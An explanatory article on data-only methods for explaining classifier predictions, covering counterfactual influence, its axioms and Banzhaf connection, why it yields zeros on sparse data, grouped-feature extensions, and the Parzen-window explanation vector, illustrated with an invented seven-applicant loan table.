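# Explaining predictions from the data distribution: counterfactual and Parzen-window influence measures, and their failure where data are sparse

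## What does it mean to explain a prediction from data alone?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A bank may use one to sort loan applications into approvals and refusals, and a hospital may use one to sort scans into healthy and suspect. Each input is a list of numbers called features, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel. The class that the program assigns to an input is the input's label. Most classifiers today learned their rule from past examples. Outsiders often cannot read this rule, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret, so a person whom the bank turns down cannot tell what counted against them.

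Explanation methods explain a classifier's output for one input at a time, called the point of interest. They usually give each feature a number, its feature influence, which measures how strongly the feature affects the output and in which direction. Most methods obtain these numbers by running the classifier on altered inputs or by reading its parameters. A smaller family, the data-only methods, uses only a table of inputs and the labels that the classifier gave them, and infers which features mattered from how the labels are distributed across the inputs.

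Three methods of this kind recur in the literature. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, imitated a classifier with a smooth function built from labelled points and used the slope of that function as the explanation. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, took a simpler approach and counted how often a change in one feature goes along with a change of label. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, listed properties that a sound measure should have and derived the family of formulas that have them, the monotone influence measures. More recently, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, start from the case of a person denied a loan by a closed, proprietary system.

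### Seven loan applicants

In an invented example, a lender has decided on seven applications. Each applicant has two features, income (in units of ten thousand a year) and years in the current job.

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | refused |
| B | 2 | 1 | refused |
| C | 3 | 1 | approved |
| D | 4 | 1 | approved |
| E | 2 | 2 | refused |
| F | 3 | 2 | approved |
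| H | 9 | 6 | approved |

The lender's hidden rule is to approve any applicant with an income above 2.5, regardless of years in job. Someone who has only the table does not know this rule.

We focus on points B and H. If one unit of income counts as the same distance as one year in the job, A, C and E each lie at distance 1 from B, and F lies at 1.41. H is more isolated, with its nearest neighbour, D, 7.07 away. We know the rule here, so we also know the right answers. Any rise in income of more than 0.5 would turn B's refusal into an approval. H would keep the loan unless income fell by 6.5 or more. Years in job affect neither decision.

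### Three levels of access

How much an investigator can find out depends on what they have access to. An outside auditor, a journalist or a court may have only records of past decisions. The defining limit of this data-only position is that the investigator cannot query the model about an applicant who is not in the records. A customer with an interface has query access, so they can enter an imaginary applicant with an income of 2.6 and one year in the job and see the model's prediction. The developer has internal access and can inspect the model's parameters, its gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes).

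The auditing literature makes similar distinctions under other names. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs, and white-box access as full access to weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to train the model further. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "black-box" more loosely, for an investigator who has only inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour, typically a regulator who arrives after the fact. A regulator with a log of decisions but no way to query the system would meet the looser definition but not the stricter one. "Black-box" therefore leaves unclear whether the investigator can query the model, which is the distinction that matters for data-only methods, so "query access" is the safer phrase.

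*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least query access, since it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. This seems a reasonable demand on the companies that run such systems, but it does not help an applicant or auditor who lacks access today. Sliwinski and colleagues object to querying itself, because it may require predictions on inputs that make no sense. For example, a method that mixes the features of men and women in a set of medical records could end up querying the classifier about pregnant men, and it is unclear how useful the answer would be.

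Some methods fit more than one level. Baehrens and colleagues wrote for a user who can label as many new points as needed with the classifier, but their formula requires only labelled points and works equally well on a table of points labelled earlier.

### "Influence" and "counterfactual"

Both words have a second meaning in neighbouring research, and in each case the two meanings are easy to confuse.

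Feature influence concerns the columns of the table. Other work measures the influence of its rows, meaning how the model would have turned out if a certain example had been missing from its training. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these two problems feature attribution and data attribution, and adds component attribution for the role of a model's internal parts. In statistics, the older use of "influence" is about rows. Baehrens and colleagues write that the classical influence function describes the effect of removing a data point, whereas their explanation describes the effect of moving one. For H, feature influence describes what would happen to the decision if H earned less. Whether H's record helped to train the lender's model is a separate question, and the seven applicants need not have been training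 examples.

The sign of a feature's influence also depends on convention. For Sliwinski and colleagues, a positive number means that raising the feature makes the point's current label more likely. B's label is refusal, which a higher income makes less likely, so income's influence should be negative for B. In the two-class case, Baehrens and colleagues take the slope of the probability of the positive class, so if approval is the positive class, income's influence for B is positive. Even with the convention settled, a positive attribution does not in general imply that increasing the feature will increase the model's output, and a zero does not imply that the model is insensitive to the feature, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows.

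Datta and colleagues' measure, counterfactual influence, counts pairs of records. B and C form one such pair for income because they have the same years in job but different incomes and different decisions. A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, is a single changed input that the model would classify differently. People usually want it as advice. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, for example, an applicant asks whether a better credit score would change the prediction. The best advice for B would be that an income just above 2.5 is enough. With only the table, we can only point B to C, who earns 3 and got the loan, and we can't say how much less would have been enough.

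### The rule, the pattern and the cause

An explanation can describe the model's rule, the pattern in the data, or cause and effect in the world. In the example, these three kinds of explanation differ on years in job.

Years in job have no influence in the lender's rule, but they are associated with the decisions in the table. The four approved applicants have been in their jobs for 2.5 years on average and the three refused ones for 1.33, so knowing the years would help a little in guessing a decision. This association comes entirely from H, without whom both groups average 1.33 years. Years in job could also affect the decision causally. If long service brings pay rises, B could get the loan by staying in the job until income passes 2.5, even though the lender never looks at years in job. This effect can't be found in the table or the lender's code.

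*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave the contrast between rule and pattern its usual name and argued that the right choice depends on the application. One choice performed better in its credit risk example, and the other in its biological discovery example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution. These associations can be read as causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state and that the data satisfy even more rarely.

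A data-only method explains the pattern in the data, even if its user hopes to explain the lender's rule. A second lender who approves any income above 2.5, and also anyone with more than five years in the job, would have made the same seven decisions. But if H's income fell to 2, the first lender would refuse the loan and the second would still grant it. No calculation on the table can distinguish the two lenders. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers which agree on all the labels receive exactly the same estimated explanation. The lenders apply the same rule to anyone resembling B and disagree only about applicants with low incomes and more than five years in the job, none of whom appear in the table.

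The problem also arises with real records. Sliwinski and colleagues applied their measure to 398,684 arrest records behind a risk score that the Chicago police used. The scoring algorithm used eight attributes, not including race. Yet for one person, race received an influence of 38.55, against 22.12 for a narcotics arrest, which the algorithm did use. This is probably because race correlates with attributes that the algorithm used. The researchers conclude that only query access could establish that race was not an input. Race's measured influence may be sound as a description of who receives high scores, but it is not evidence of what the program computes.

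Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge this limit. They trained their system on synthetic tables for which they could calculate the right attributions, and it returns the most plausible attribution given the data. They then compared its output with the actual Shapley values of hidden models. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to a prediction over the possible combinations of the other features. On 11 public datasets, with a random forest (a classifier that pools many decision trees) as the hidden model, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. The system is meant to explain the data rather than any one model, so a low correlation is not strictly an error, though it is one for an applicant who wants to know about this particular lender.

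The source of the labels also matters. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) propose a method that uses only stored predictions to compare how common a feature's value is inside and outside the predicted class. They call it the first method to explain predictions directly from the data distribution, which is hard to reconcile with the 2009 work. They also point out that if the true outcomes replace the classifier's predictions, the same formula explains the class structure of the data rather than the classifier. In the loan example, a table of who later repaid would produce an explanation of repayment, and nothing in the output would show that the labels had changed.

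### Data density and the Parzen window

B has neighbours and H has none. Stating this precisely requires a measure of data density, the expected number of points per unit of volume around a given place. Volume is length when there is one feature and area when there are two.

The standard way to estimate density from a sample is the Parzen window, also known as kernel density estimation, which Li and Ting trace to a paper by Rosenblatt from 1956. For $n$ data points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with $d$ features each, the estimate at a place $x$ is

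$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_\sigma(x - x_i), \qquad k_\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The kernel $k_\sigma$, here a Gaussian (bell curve), falls as the distance $\lVert z\rVert$ grows, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly. The result $\hat p$ is a probability density, which integrates to 1 over the whole space, so multiplying it by $n$ gives the expected number of points per unit of volume.

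In one dimension, the procedure places a bell-shaped bump of the same width over each of the seven incomes (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9), adds up the heights of the bumps at every position, and divides by seven. The bumps over the six lower incomes merge into one hill with its top at 2.5, and H's bump is separate, at 9. With $\sigma = 1$, the estimate is 0.238 at the top of the hill, which corresponds to 1.67 applicants per unit of income. It drops to 0.005, or 0.04 applicants, in the gap at 6.5. At 9 it is 0.057, or 0.40 applicants, and almost all of that comes from H's own bump. From the other six applicants alone, the estimate at 9 would be about 0.00000025.

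The bandwidth determines what counts as near. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the hill breaks up into separate spikes, one for each income level. At $\sigma = 10$ all seven bumps blur into one broad mound with H inside it. Sparsity is therefore relative to a distance, and a sparse region is a part of the input space with few or no data points within the distance that counts as near for the method in use. The sum of the approved applicants' bumps divided by the sum of everyone's bumps gives an estimate of the probability of approval, and the slope of that estimate is the explanation vector of Baehrens and colleagues.

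### The claim about sparse regions

Sliwinski and colleagues remark, without deriving it, that data-only methods will work on any dataset but will not be "particularly informative in sparse regions of the dataset". Their evidence comes from a set of 12,156 photographs of happy and sad faces, each with 2,304 pixels as its features. None of the three measures they compared gave a meaningful explanation for one tilted face among mostly upright ones. They attribute this to the scarcity of similar pictures. This is plausible, but a single picture cannot show how isolated a point must be before an explanation fails, or whether every data-only method fails in the same way.

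"Not informative" could also mean two things. A method might return zero for every feature of H, so the user at least learns nothing false. Or it might return a definite but wrong figure, such as one that credits H's approval to six years in the job. If the claim is right, a data-only method should be able to identify income as the feature that mattered for B, but not reliably for H.

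## How does counterfactual influence work, and why does it often come out as zero?

Datta and colleagues proposed counterfactual influence, which counts pairs of records, like B and C, that differ in only one feature and received different decisions.

Let $S$ be the table and $v(\mathbf a)$ the label of a record $\mathbf a$, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Let $(\mathbf a_{-i}, b)$ stand for the record $\mathbf a$ with the value of feature $i$ replaced by $b$. The influence of feature $i$ is

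$$\chi_i=\sum_{\mathbf a\in S}\;\sum_{b\,:\,(\mathbf a_{-i},b)\in S}\bigl|v(\mathbf a_{-i},b)-v(\mathbf a)\bigr|.$$

The outer sum runs over all the records. For each one, the inner sum counts the records that match it on every feature except $i$ but have a different label. The total therefore counts each such pair twice, once for each record in the pair.

Four applicants have been in their jobs for one year. The lender refused A and B and approved C and D, which makes four pairs with different decisions. E and F, with two years each, make a fifth. Each pair counts once for each applicant in it, so income scores 10. Dividing by the seven applicants gives about 1.43, the average number of matching records with the opposite decision per applicant. For years in job, only two pairs match on income, B with E and C with F. Both applicants in each pair received the same decision, so years in job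 scores 0. Both results agree with the lender's rule.

No one else earns 9 or has been in a job for six years, so H is not part of any pair, and deleting H would not change either total.

The measure describes the whole table, not a single applicant. An applicant's inner sum gives a figure for that applicant alone. For B, it is 2 for income and 0 for years in job. For H, it is 0 for both, although H got the loan entirely because of income. The formula uses the absolute difference between labels, so income's score of 10 shows that income matters, but not whether a higher income helps.

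### The axioms

Datta and colleagues took their approach from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide credit among players who act together. They listed properties (axioms) that a measure of influence should have and proved that only one formula satisfies all of them.

The symmetry axiom has two parts. Feature symmetry means that renaming the columns does not change their scores. State symmetry means that relabelling the values within a column does not change any score. If we changed every income of 1 to 9 and every 9 to 1, income would still score 10. The measure treats incomes as names, so a step from 2 to 3 counts as much as a step from 2 to 9. That is reasonable for a feature such as language, but it ignores the order of the incomes.

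Under the dummy axiom, a feature scores 0 if no two records in the table that differ only in that feature have different labels.

Under the disjoint union axiom, if we keep the approved applicants fixed and divide the refused ones into two batches, the scores from the two batches must add up to the score from the full table. The same must hold if we divide the approved applicants instead. With C, D, F and H approved, the batch of A and B gives income a score of 8 and the batch of E gives it 2, for a total of 10.

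### Why additivity will not do

Game theorists normally use a different axiom, additivity. If we add the outputs of two classifiers on the same inputs, a feature's influence on the sum should equal the sum of its influences on each classifier. Datta and colleagues showed that additivity, together with symmetry and the dummy axiom, forces every influence to be zero.

Suppose, for example, that applicants have either high or low income and either long or short service, and the table contains all four combinations. One classifier approves only applicants with high income and long service, and another approves only those with low income and long service. Swapping "high" and "low" income turns one classifier into the other, so by state symmetry income has the same influence, $c$, on both. Their sum approves everyone with long service, whatever their income, so income is a dummy and its influence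 on the sum is 0. Additivity then gives $2c=0$, so $c=0$.

Income therefore has no influence on a classifier that approves a single combination, even though income matters there. Every other classifier is a sum of such classifiers, so income has no influence on any of them. The same argument applies to any feature and any number of values.

Counterfactual influence avoids this result because it isn't additive. It measures absolute differences, so income scores 2 for each of the two classifiers. Income scores 0 for their sum because its opposite effects cancel when we add the outputs. Datta and colleagues note that additivity is usable when measuring the influence of one particular value, such as gender being set to "female".

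### Why only one formula is left

If disjoint union replaces additivity, the three axioms determine the formula up to a constant factor. The proof first groups records that have the same values for every feature except $i$. When feature $i$ is income, the groups are the applicants with one year in the job, those with two years, and H alone.

1. By disjoint union, the total score is a sum of smaller scores, each comparing the approved members of one group with the refused members of the same or another group.
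2. If the two groups are different, no approved record in the comparison matches a refused one. Feature $i$ is then a dummy and the comparison scores 0, so only comparisons within a group remain.
3. By state symmetry, a comparison within a group can depend only on the number of approved members, $w$, and refused members, $l$, and not on which values they have.
4. By disjoint union again, the score is additive in $w$ and in $l$. It must therefore be $w\,l$ times the score of a single approved record against a single refused one.
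5. By feature symmetry, that basic score is the same constant for all features.

The result is a constant times the sum of $w\,l$ over the groups. For income this sum is $2\times2+1\times1+1\times0=5$, half the score of 10, because $\chi$ counts each pair twice.

The second step also explains what happens to H. A feature with no matching pairs counts as a dummy because the table contains no counterexample. The axioms therefore require a score of 0 both when the data are missing and when the feature has no effect, a defect shared by every measure that satisfies them. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that a real table may contain no matching pairs, and they call the extension to such data an important next step.

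The product $w\,l$ is largest when a group divides evenly between the two labels, so the score depends on where the lender's threshold falls as well as on whether the lender uses the feature. Among the four applicants with one year in the job, a threshold of 2.5 produces four pairs, a threshold of 3.5 would produce three, and a threshold of 4.5 would produce none, although all three rules depend on income alone. Datta and colleagues prove that, for classifiers that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, features with larger absolute weights have larger influence when the features range evenly from 0 to 1. But their example shows that raising a feature's weight can lower its influence, so scores are safer for comparing features within one classifier than for comparing classifiers.

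### Voting power, weights and distances

When every feature has two values and the table contains every combination once, the measure reduces to the Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 to measure power in weighted voting. Each feature corresponds to a voter, a value of 1 to a vote in favour, and approval to the motion passing. A voter's raw Banzhaf index is the number of losing coalitions of other voters that would win if this voter joined.

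Suppose four voters have 1, 1, 4 and 3 votes, and the quota is 6. The third voter is decisive in five of the eight possible coalitions of the others, so its normalised index is 5/8, or 0.625. The other voters have 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. Counterfactual influence gives the third voter 10, twice the raw count, because it counts each switch in both directions. For the two measures to match, an extra vote must also never turn a win into a defeat. Otherwise, the Banzhaf formula would subtract such cases and counterfactual influence would add them.

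Datta and colleagues also describe two variants. The first gives each record a weight $w(\mathbf a)$, which might be the number of times the record occurs:

$$\chi_i^w=\sum_{\mathbf a\in S}\;\sum_{b\,:\,(\mathbf a_{-i},b)\in S}w(\mathbf a)\,\bigl|v(\mathbf a_{-i},b)-v(\mathbf a)\bigr|.$$

The second replaces the change of label with a distance $d$:

$$\chi_i^d=\sum_{\mathbf a\in S}\;\sum_{b\,:\,(\mathbf a_{-i},b)\in S}d\bigl((\mathbf a_{-i},b),\mathbf a\bigr).$$

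This makes it possible to study outputs more complicated than yes or no. Both variants keep the matching condition, so they still give 0 where no two records differ in only one feature.

### The Google advertising study

Datta and colleagues tried the distance version on Google's display advertising. They used three features from Google's settings page, gender (male or female), age (18–24, 35–44 or 55–64) and language (English or Spanish), which give $2\times3\times2=12$ profiles. They ran 12 automated browsers at a time, one for each profile, and had each reload the BBC news page ten times. After 100 rounds they had 1,200 simulated users and 32,451 advertisements, of which 763 were distinct. To reduce noise, they kept the 55 advertisements that appeared more than 100 times.

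Each profile then had a list of 55 numbers, one for each advertisement, and the distance between two profiles was the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between their lists. Influence was 0.124 for gender, 0.120 for age and 0.141 for language. Datta and colleagues concluded that no feature had a strong influence on advertising as a whole. The highest influence they found on a single advertisement was 0.167, for language, on a Spanish advertisement that Google had shown only to browsers set to Spanish.

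We can check this last figure using each profile's share of the advertisement's appearances. The six Spanish profiles together have a share of 1 and the six English ones 0, so the differences add up to 1 in each direction. Dividing the total of 2 by 12 profiles gives 0.167, the highest score language could get. If the researchers divided the overall figures in the same way, age has an advantage over gender, because each profile has two partners of a different age but only one of a different gender. A score of 0.120 for age would then mean a smaller effect per comparison than 0.124 for gender.

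The researchers created all 12 profiles themselves, so no pairs were missing. Gender and language each had six matching pairs, and age had twelve. Because the researchers had query access, the study shows that the formula works on a complete table, but not that it works on records someone else collected. Datta and colleagues call the results "illustrative rather than informative". Complete tables also quickly become too large to build as features are added. Ten yes/no features need 1,024 profiles, and thirty need more than a billion.

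### How matching pairs disappear

With collected records, the number of matching pairs depends on chance. Suppose a table has $n$ records and $k$ yes/no features, each independent of the others and equally likely to be yes or no. Two random records differ in a given feature and agree on all the others with probability $1/2^k$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of records, so the expected number of matching pairs for that feature is

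$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2^k}.$$

For 10,000 records, the expected number of matching pairs for a given feature is about 48,800 with 10 features, 48 with 20 and 0.05 with 30. With 30 features, it would take about 46,000 records to expect one matching pair, and every two additional features double the number of records needed. A matching pair adds to the score only if its two labels differ.

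Matches are even rarer when features have more values. With ten features that each take ten equally likely values, 10,000 records contain an expected 0.045 pairs for a given feature, about the same as with thirty yes/no features. Measurements on a continuous scale almost never match. Suppose the lender recorded income to the cent and length of service to the hour, so that B earned 2.01 after 1.03 years in the job and C earned 3.02 after 1.05 years. If all seven applicants had slightly different figures, no two would agree on either feature. Income's score would fall from 10 to 0 and years in job would stay at 0, even though the lender had applied the same rule and made the same decisions.

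Pairs of records that differ in only one attribute are more common when features are unevenly distributed. If only 8% of people have a given attribute, two random people agree on it 85% of the time. With thirty independent attributes like that, 10,000 records would contain about 73,000 such pairs for each attribute. Whether the measure can work therefore depends on how the features are distributed as well as on how many there are.

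When features depend on each other, there may be no pair of records that differ in only one of them, however large the table is. If the lender added a column for monthly income, no two applicants could differ in annual income alone, so both income columns would score 0.

Sliwinski and colleagues say the measure gives zero influence on real data because it needs such pairs. They credit the finding of zero influence to a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick, which introduced Quantitative Input Influence, a successor that alters inputs and queries the classifier on the altered versions.

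### An extension for dependent features

Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez (2025) kept to recorded data and tried to account for features that go together. In *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems*, they had the user sort the features into groups before counting pairs. They based this on the Banzhaf–Owen value, a version of the Banzhaf index for voters who belong to blocs. In the example with 1, 1, 4 and 3 votes, the first voter is decisive only when voters 2 and 3 are in favour and voter 4 is not. If voters 3 and 4 form a bloc, that never happens, and the first voter's power falls from 0.125 to 0.

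When yes/no features tend to have the same value, the method scores each one by discarding every record in which the features within any other group differ in value, then counting matching pairs among the remaining records. Davila-Pena and colleagues proved that this is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that satisfies the earlier axioms and two new ones. The first new axiom is that removing one feature from a group doesn't change the scores of the others in it. The second is that a feature alone in its group gets the original measure, calculated on the remaining records.

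One of the researchers' examples has 20 COVID-19 patients, with five yes/no features and a label for whether the patient needed hospital care or died. When the features are not grouped, diabetes has an influence score of 6, from three pairs of patients. Older age and dementia tend to occur together in these data, and grouping them lowers the score for diabetes to 2. The score drops because the method discards the four patients who were older without dementia or younger with it, and those four made up two of the three pairs for diabetes. Those patients were real, and their outcomes are evidence about diabetes. The researchers suggest that age and dementia together may account for more of the outcome, but the loss of the two pairs is a simpler explanation for the drop.

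Grouping therefore makes the shortage of pairs worse. It also doesn't help with duplicate columns, because even if annual and monthly income belong to the same group, the method still looks for applicants who differ in one but not the other.

### Car crashes

Davila-Pena and colleagues tested both versions on 17,565 records of front-seat occupants of cars that crashed in the United States between 1997 and 2002, 777 of whom died. Each record has ten yes/no features, such as whether the car was travelling faster than 55 km/h. They trained several classifiers to predict death, then measured influence on the predictions. The main classifiers were a random forest, a support vector machine (which separates the classes with the widest margin it can) and logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability). The table gives the highest scores without groups, first for all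 records and then for a sample with 777 deaths and 777 survivors.

| Classifier | Deaths predicted among all records | Highest scores, all records | Highest scores, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69 | speed 0.43, frontal crash 0.12, driver or passenger 0.04 | seat belt 8.15, person's age 3.79, frontal crash 3.33 |
| Support vector machine | 0 | all zero | frontal crash 6.40, seat belt 3.60, person's age 2.51 |
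| Logistic regression | 101 | frontal crash 0.35, speed 0.20, seat belt 0.08 | seat belt 7.11, frontal crash 5.10, person's age 4.78 |

The support vector machine's scores were zero because it predicted survival for everyone. Missing pairs cannot explain the zeros, since ten yes/no features allow at most 1,024 different profiles, so 17,565 records contain plenty of matches, and the other two classifiers got non-zero scores on the same people. Davila-Pena and colleagues describe the zeros as inconclusive, but the zeros seem accurate to me because no feature changed the prediction for anyone in the table.

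Balancing the sample produced non-zero scores but also changed the ranking. For the random forest, speed fell from first to fourth. Davila-Pena and colleagues train each classifier on the same records it then labels, so balancing the sample produces a different classifier, and the new scores apply to that classifier, not the original. They warn that balancing alters the nature of the problem.

One feature, whether an airbag had activated, scored 0 for every classifier and grouping. These zeros are hard to interpret because the table also records whether the car had an airbag and whether it worked correctly. If those two features largely determine activation, few or no people can differ in activation alone. The number of matching pairs would show whether this explains the zeros, but the published scores do not include it. The paper's 2024 preprint assigned the zeros to a different feature,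 whether the person was the driver or a passenger, and the journal version corrected the labels.

### Music listeners and bank customers

The second data set records which of 285 artists each of 1,226 people had listened to. Davila-Pena and colleagues call it a Spotify database, but the manual for their software, Davila-Pena's *Game Theory-Based Influence Measures* (2024), attributes the data to last.fm, another music service. They kept the 75 most popular artists and, for each of ten of them, examined how listening to the other 74 influenced a classifier's prediction about that artist.

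For eight of the ten artists, all except Rihanna and Metallica, every score was 0 for the support vector machine and logistic regression under both groupings. A rough calculation suggests that matching pairs were scarce even before grouping. On average, an artist's audience was about 8% of the listeners. If people chose artists independently, 1,226 listeners would provide about one matching pair per artist, and grouping then discards some listeners. Real tastes are not independent, so the true number may be quite different. The zeros could also come from constant predictions, since each artist had a small audience.

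The researchers did not report the original, ungrouped measure for the 75 artists, saying that so many features made it infeasible to compute. This is puzzling, because the measure sums only over pairs of recorded listeners, and an ordinary computer can compare all 750,925 pairs quickly. The Banzhaf index, by contrast, is hard to compute because the number of coalitions doubles with each voter.

The journal version adds a dataset of 43,193 customers of a Portuguese bank, with 14 yes/no features and a label for whether the customer took out a savings deposit. The researchers first split the features into three groups: eight personal features, four about the current sales campaign, and two about earlier campaigns. Only the personal features received non-zero scores, and the researchers concluded that the campaign features appeared irrelevant.

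The way the features are grouped may explain the zeros. To score a feature of the earlier campaigns, the method keeps only customers whose eight personal features are all yes or all no, and whose four current-campaign features are also all yes or all no. If the features were independent and evenly split, about 42 of the 43,193 customers would remain, against about 2,700 for scoring a personal feature. When the researchers split the personal features into two groups of four, having been contacted in an earlier campaign, which had scored 0, ranked first for the random forest.

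Sampling can also produce a score of zero, because a sample can miss rare pairs. For the bank data, Davila-Pena and colleagues estimated the scores from random samples of a tenth of the records. On the crash data, where they could compare such estimates with exact results, the correlations were above 0.99. But on the bank data with the first grouping, one round of sampling gave the length of the sales call a score of 0 for the random forest, and another gave it 0.23. The measure is a sum of terms that are never negative, so a true score of 0 would produce 0 in every sample. The length of the call therefore had some influence, and the first estimate was too low.

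### Telling the zeros apart

A zero can mean that the feature has no effect, that the dataset has no matching pairs, or that the classifier gives every record the same label. We can't tell which from the score alone, but we can if we also count the matching pairs and the records with each label. The table gives the pair counts for the seven applicants. In its last row, the lender refuses everyone.

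| Version of the loan table | Matching pairs for income | Score for income | Matching pairs for years in job | Score for years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Every figure slightly different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone refused | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the original table, the zero for years in job rests on two comparisons, which is weak evidence. If years in job reversed the decision in half of all such pairs, two independent pairs would still both show no reversal a quarter of the time. Both pairs also compare one year with two, at incomes of 2 and 3, so they are no evidence about an applicant with six years. The zeros in the second row rest on no comparisons and should read "unknown". In the last row, the label column shows the reason.

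The bank data show why the labels are worth checking directly. The support vector machine predicted that 1,424 customers would take out a deposit, so its predictions varied, yet every estimated influence score on the full data was 0. Davila-Pena and colleagues connect this with the small share of positive labels, which can make useful pairs rarer, but the zeros must then come from pairs that the table lacked, the grouping discarded or the sample missed. The zeros do not show that the features had no effect on the predictions.

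### Can binning or merging bring the pairs back?

Binning, which replaces exact values with ranges, is an obvious fix for continuous features. If every income and length of service in the loan table had different decimals, rounding to whole numbers would restore the original table and the scores of 10 and 0. This works because the threshold of 2.5 is halfway between two whole numbers.

Other bins can give a positive score to a feature that has no influence. Suppose we sort incomes into ranges from 0 to just under 2, from 2 to just under 4, and so on, and leave years in job as they are. B, C, E and F now all fall into the same income range. B and F appear to differ only in years in job, and the lender refused B and approved F. C and E form another such pair. Years in job now score 4, although the lender ignores them, and income drops from 10 to 6. The decisions differed because the incomes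 differed, but the bin hid that difference. Someone who does not know the lender's rule cannot know where to put the boundaries, but can at least try several sets of bins to see whether the ranking depends on them.

When columns duplicate each other, a better remedy is to merge them into one feature. If annual and monthly income become a single feature, income scores 10 again. Merging also makes matches more common in general. With 10,000 records and thirty evenly split yes/no features, the expected number of matching pairs is 0.05 for a single feature and 1.4 for five features merged into one. However, the merged feature's score doesn't show which of the five mattered.

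Neither repair helps much with H. We could divide years in job into "one" and "more than one", which would put H in the same bin as E and F. H would then form a pair with E, whom the lender refused, and income's score would rise to 12. But H has four more years in the job than E as well as a higher income, so the pair would raise income's score even if the lender had approved H because of those extra years.

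## How does a Parzen window turn labelled data into an explanation?

Counterfactual influence uses only records that match on all features but one. The method of Baehrens and colleagues uses every record, giving less weight to more distant ones, so it returns a number for each feature even when no two applicants match on any feature.

### Imitating the classifier

If a classifier outputs a probability for each class, the slope of that probability at a given point shows which features matter there. Many classifiers don't output probabilities. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier assigns the majority label among the k closest training examples, so its output is constant except where it jumps from one label to another. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* that gradient-based explanations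 can't be applied to it. A support vector machine computes a smooth score that is not a probability, and the slope of that score can point the wrong way where there are no training data.

Baehrens and colleagues therefore explain a smooth stand-in for the classifier, in four steps.

1. They label a set of points with the classifier, keeping its labels even where they are wrong.
2. They estimate the probability of each class at any place $x$ as that class's share of the kernel weights. If $S_+(x)$ is the sum of $k_\sigma(x-x_i)$ over the approved applicants and $S_-(x)$ the same sum over the refused ones, then

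$$p(x)=\frac{S_+(x)}{S_+(x)+S_-(x)}$$

is the estimated probability of approval. The constant in front of the kernel cancels.

3. They choose the bandwidth σ so that the stand-in gives the same labels as the classifier on as many test points as possible.
4. They differentiate the estimated probability at the point of interest. The result is the explanation vector, with one entry per feature.

The researchers mention that Gaussian process classification or logistic regression could also serve as the stand-in. Any stand-in has to be fitted carefully when there are many features.

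Each entry in the vector is the slope of the probability that the label differs from the one the classifier gave, so a positive entry means that raising the feature makes the current label less likely. B was refused, so B's vector is the slope of the probability of approval, and a positive entry for income means that earning more would help. C was approved, so C's vector is the slope of the probability of refusal, and the entry for income is negative even though earning more would help C too. Baehrens and colleagues take the current label from the classifier rather than the stand-in, so the sign still fits the real decision if the two disagree. Sliwinski and colleagues restate the method using the slope of the probability of the positive class, here approval, for every point, which reverses the sign for C but not for B.

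### The slope in compact form

Baehrens and colleagues print the derivative as a fraction containing several weighted sums. With two classes and a Gaussian kernel it simplifies a good deal. The slope of a single Gaussian bump is its height multiplied by the displacement towards its centre, divided by σ²:

$$\nabla k_\sigma(x-x_i)=k_\sigma(x-x_i)\,\frac{x_i-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Let $m_+$ be the kernel-weighted mean of the approved applicants, $\sum k_\sigma(x-x_i)\,x_i / \sum k_\sigma(x-x_i)$, and $m_-$ the same mean for the refused ones. Adding up the bumps for each class gives

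$$\nabla S_+=S_+\,\frac{m_+-x}{\sigma^2},\qquad \nabla S_-=S_-\,\frac{m_--x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The displacement $m_+-x$ is a "mean shift", which some clustering algorithms follow uphill to find the peaks of a density. *Bandwidth selection for kernel estimation in mixed multi-dimensional spaces* (2007) gives the same identity for a general bandwidth matrix. The quotient rule then yields

$$\nabla p=\frac{S_-\nabla S_+-S_+\nabla S_-}{(S_++S_-)^2}=p(1-p)\,\frac{m_+-m_-}{\sigma^2}.$$

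The point of interest $x$ has dropped out of the difference, although it still determines all the weights.

The vector $m_+-m_-$ points from the average nearby refused applicant to the average nearby approved one. It alone determines how the features rank and the sign of each one's influence. If nearby approved applicants earn more than nearby refused ones but have been in their jobs equally long, income gets a positive entry and years in job gets zero.

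The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how mixed the neighbourhood is. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when approvals and refusals carry equal weight, and approaches zero when one label dominates. It multiplies every feature's influence equally, so it changes the length of the vector but not its direction.

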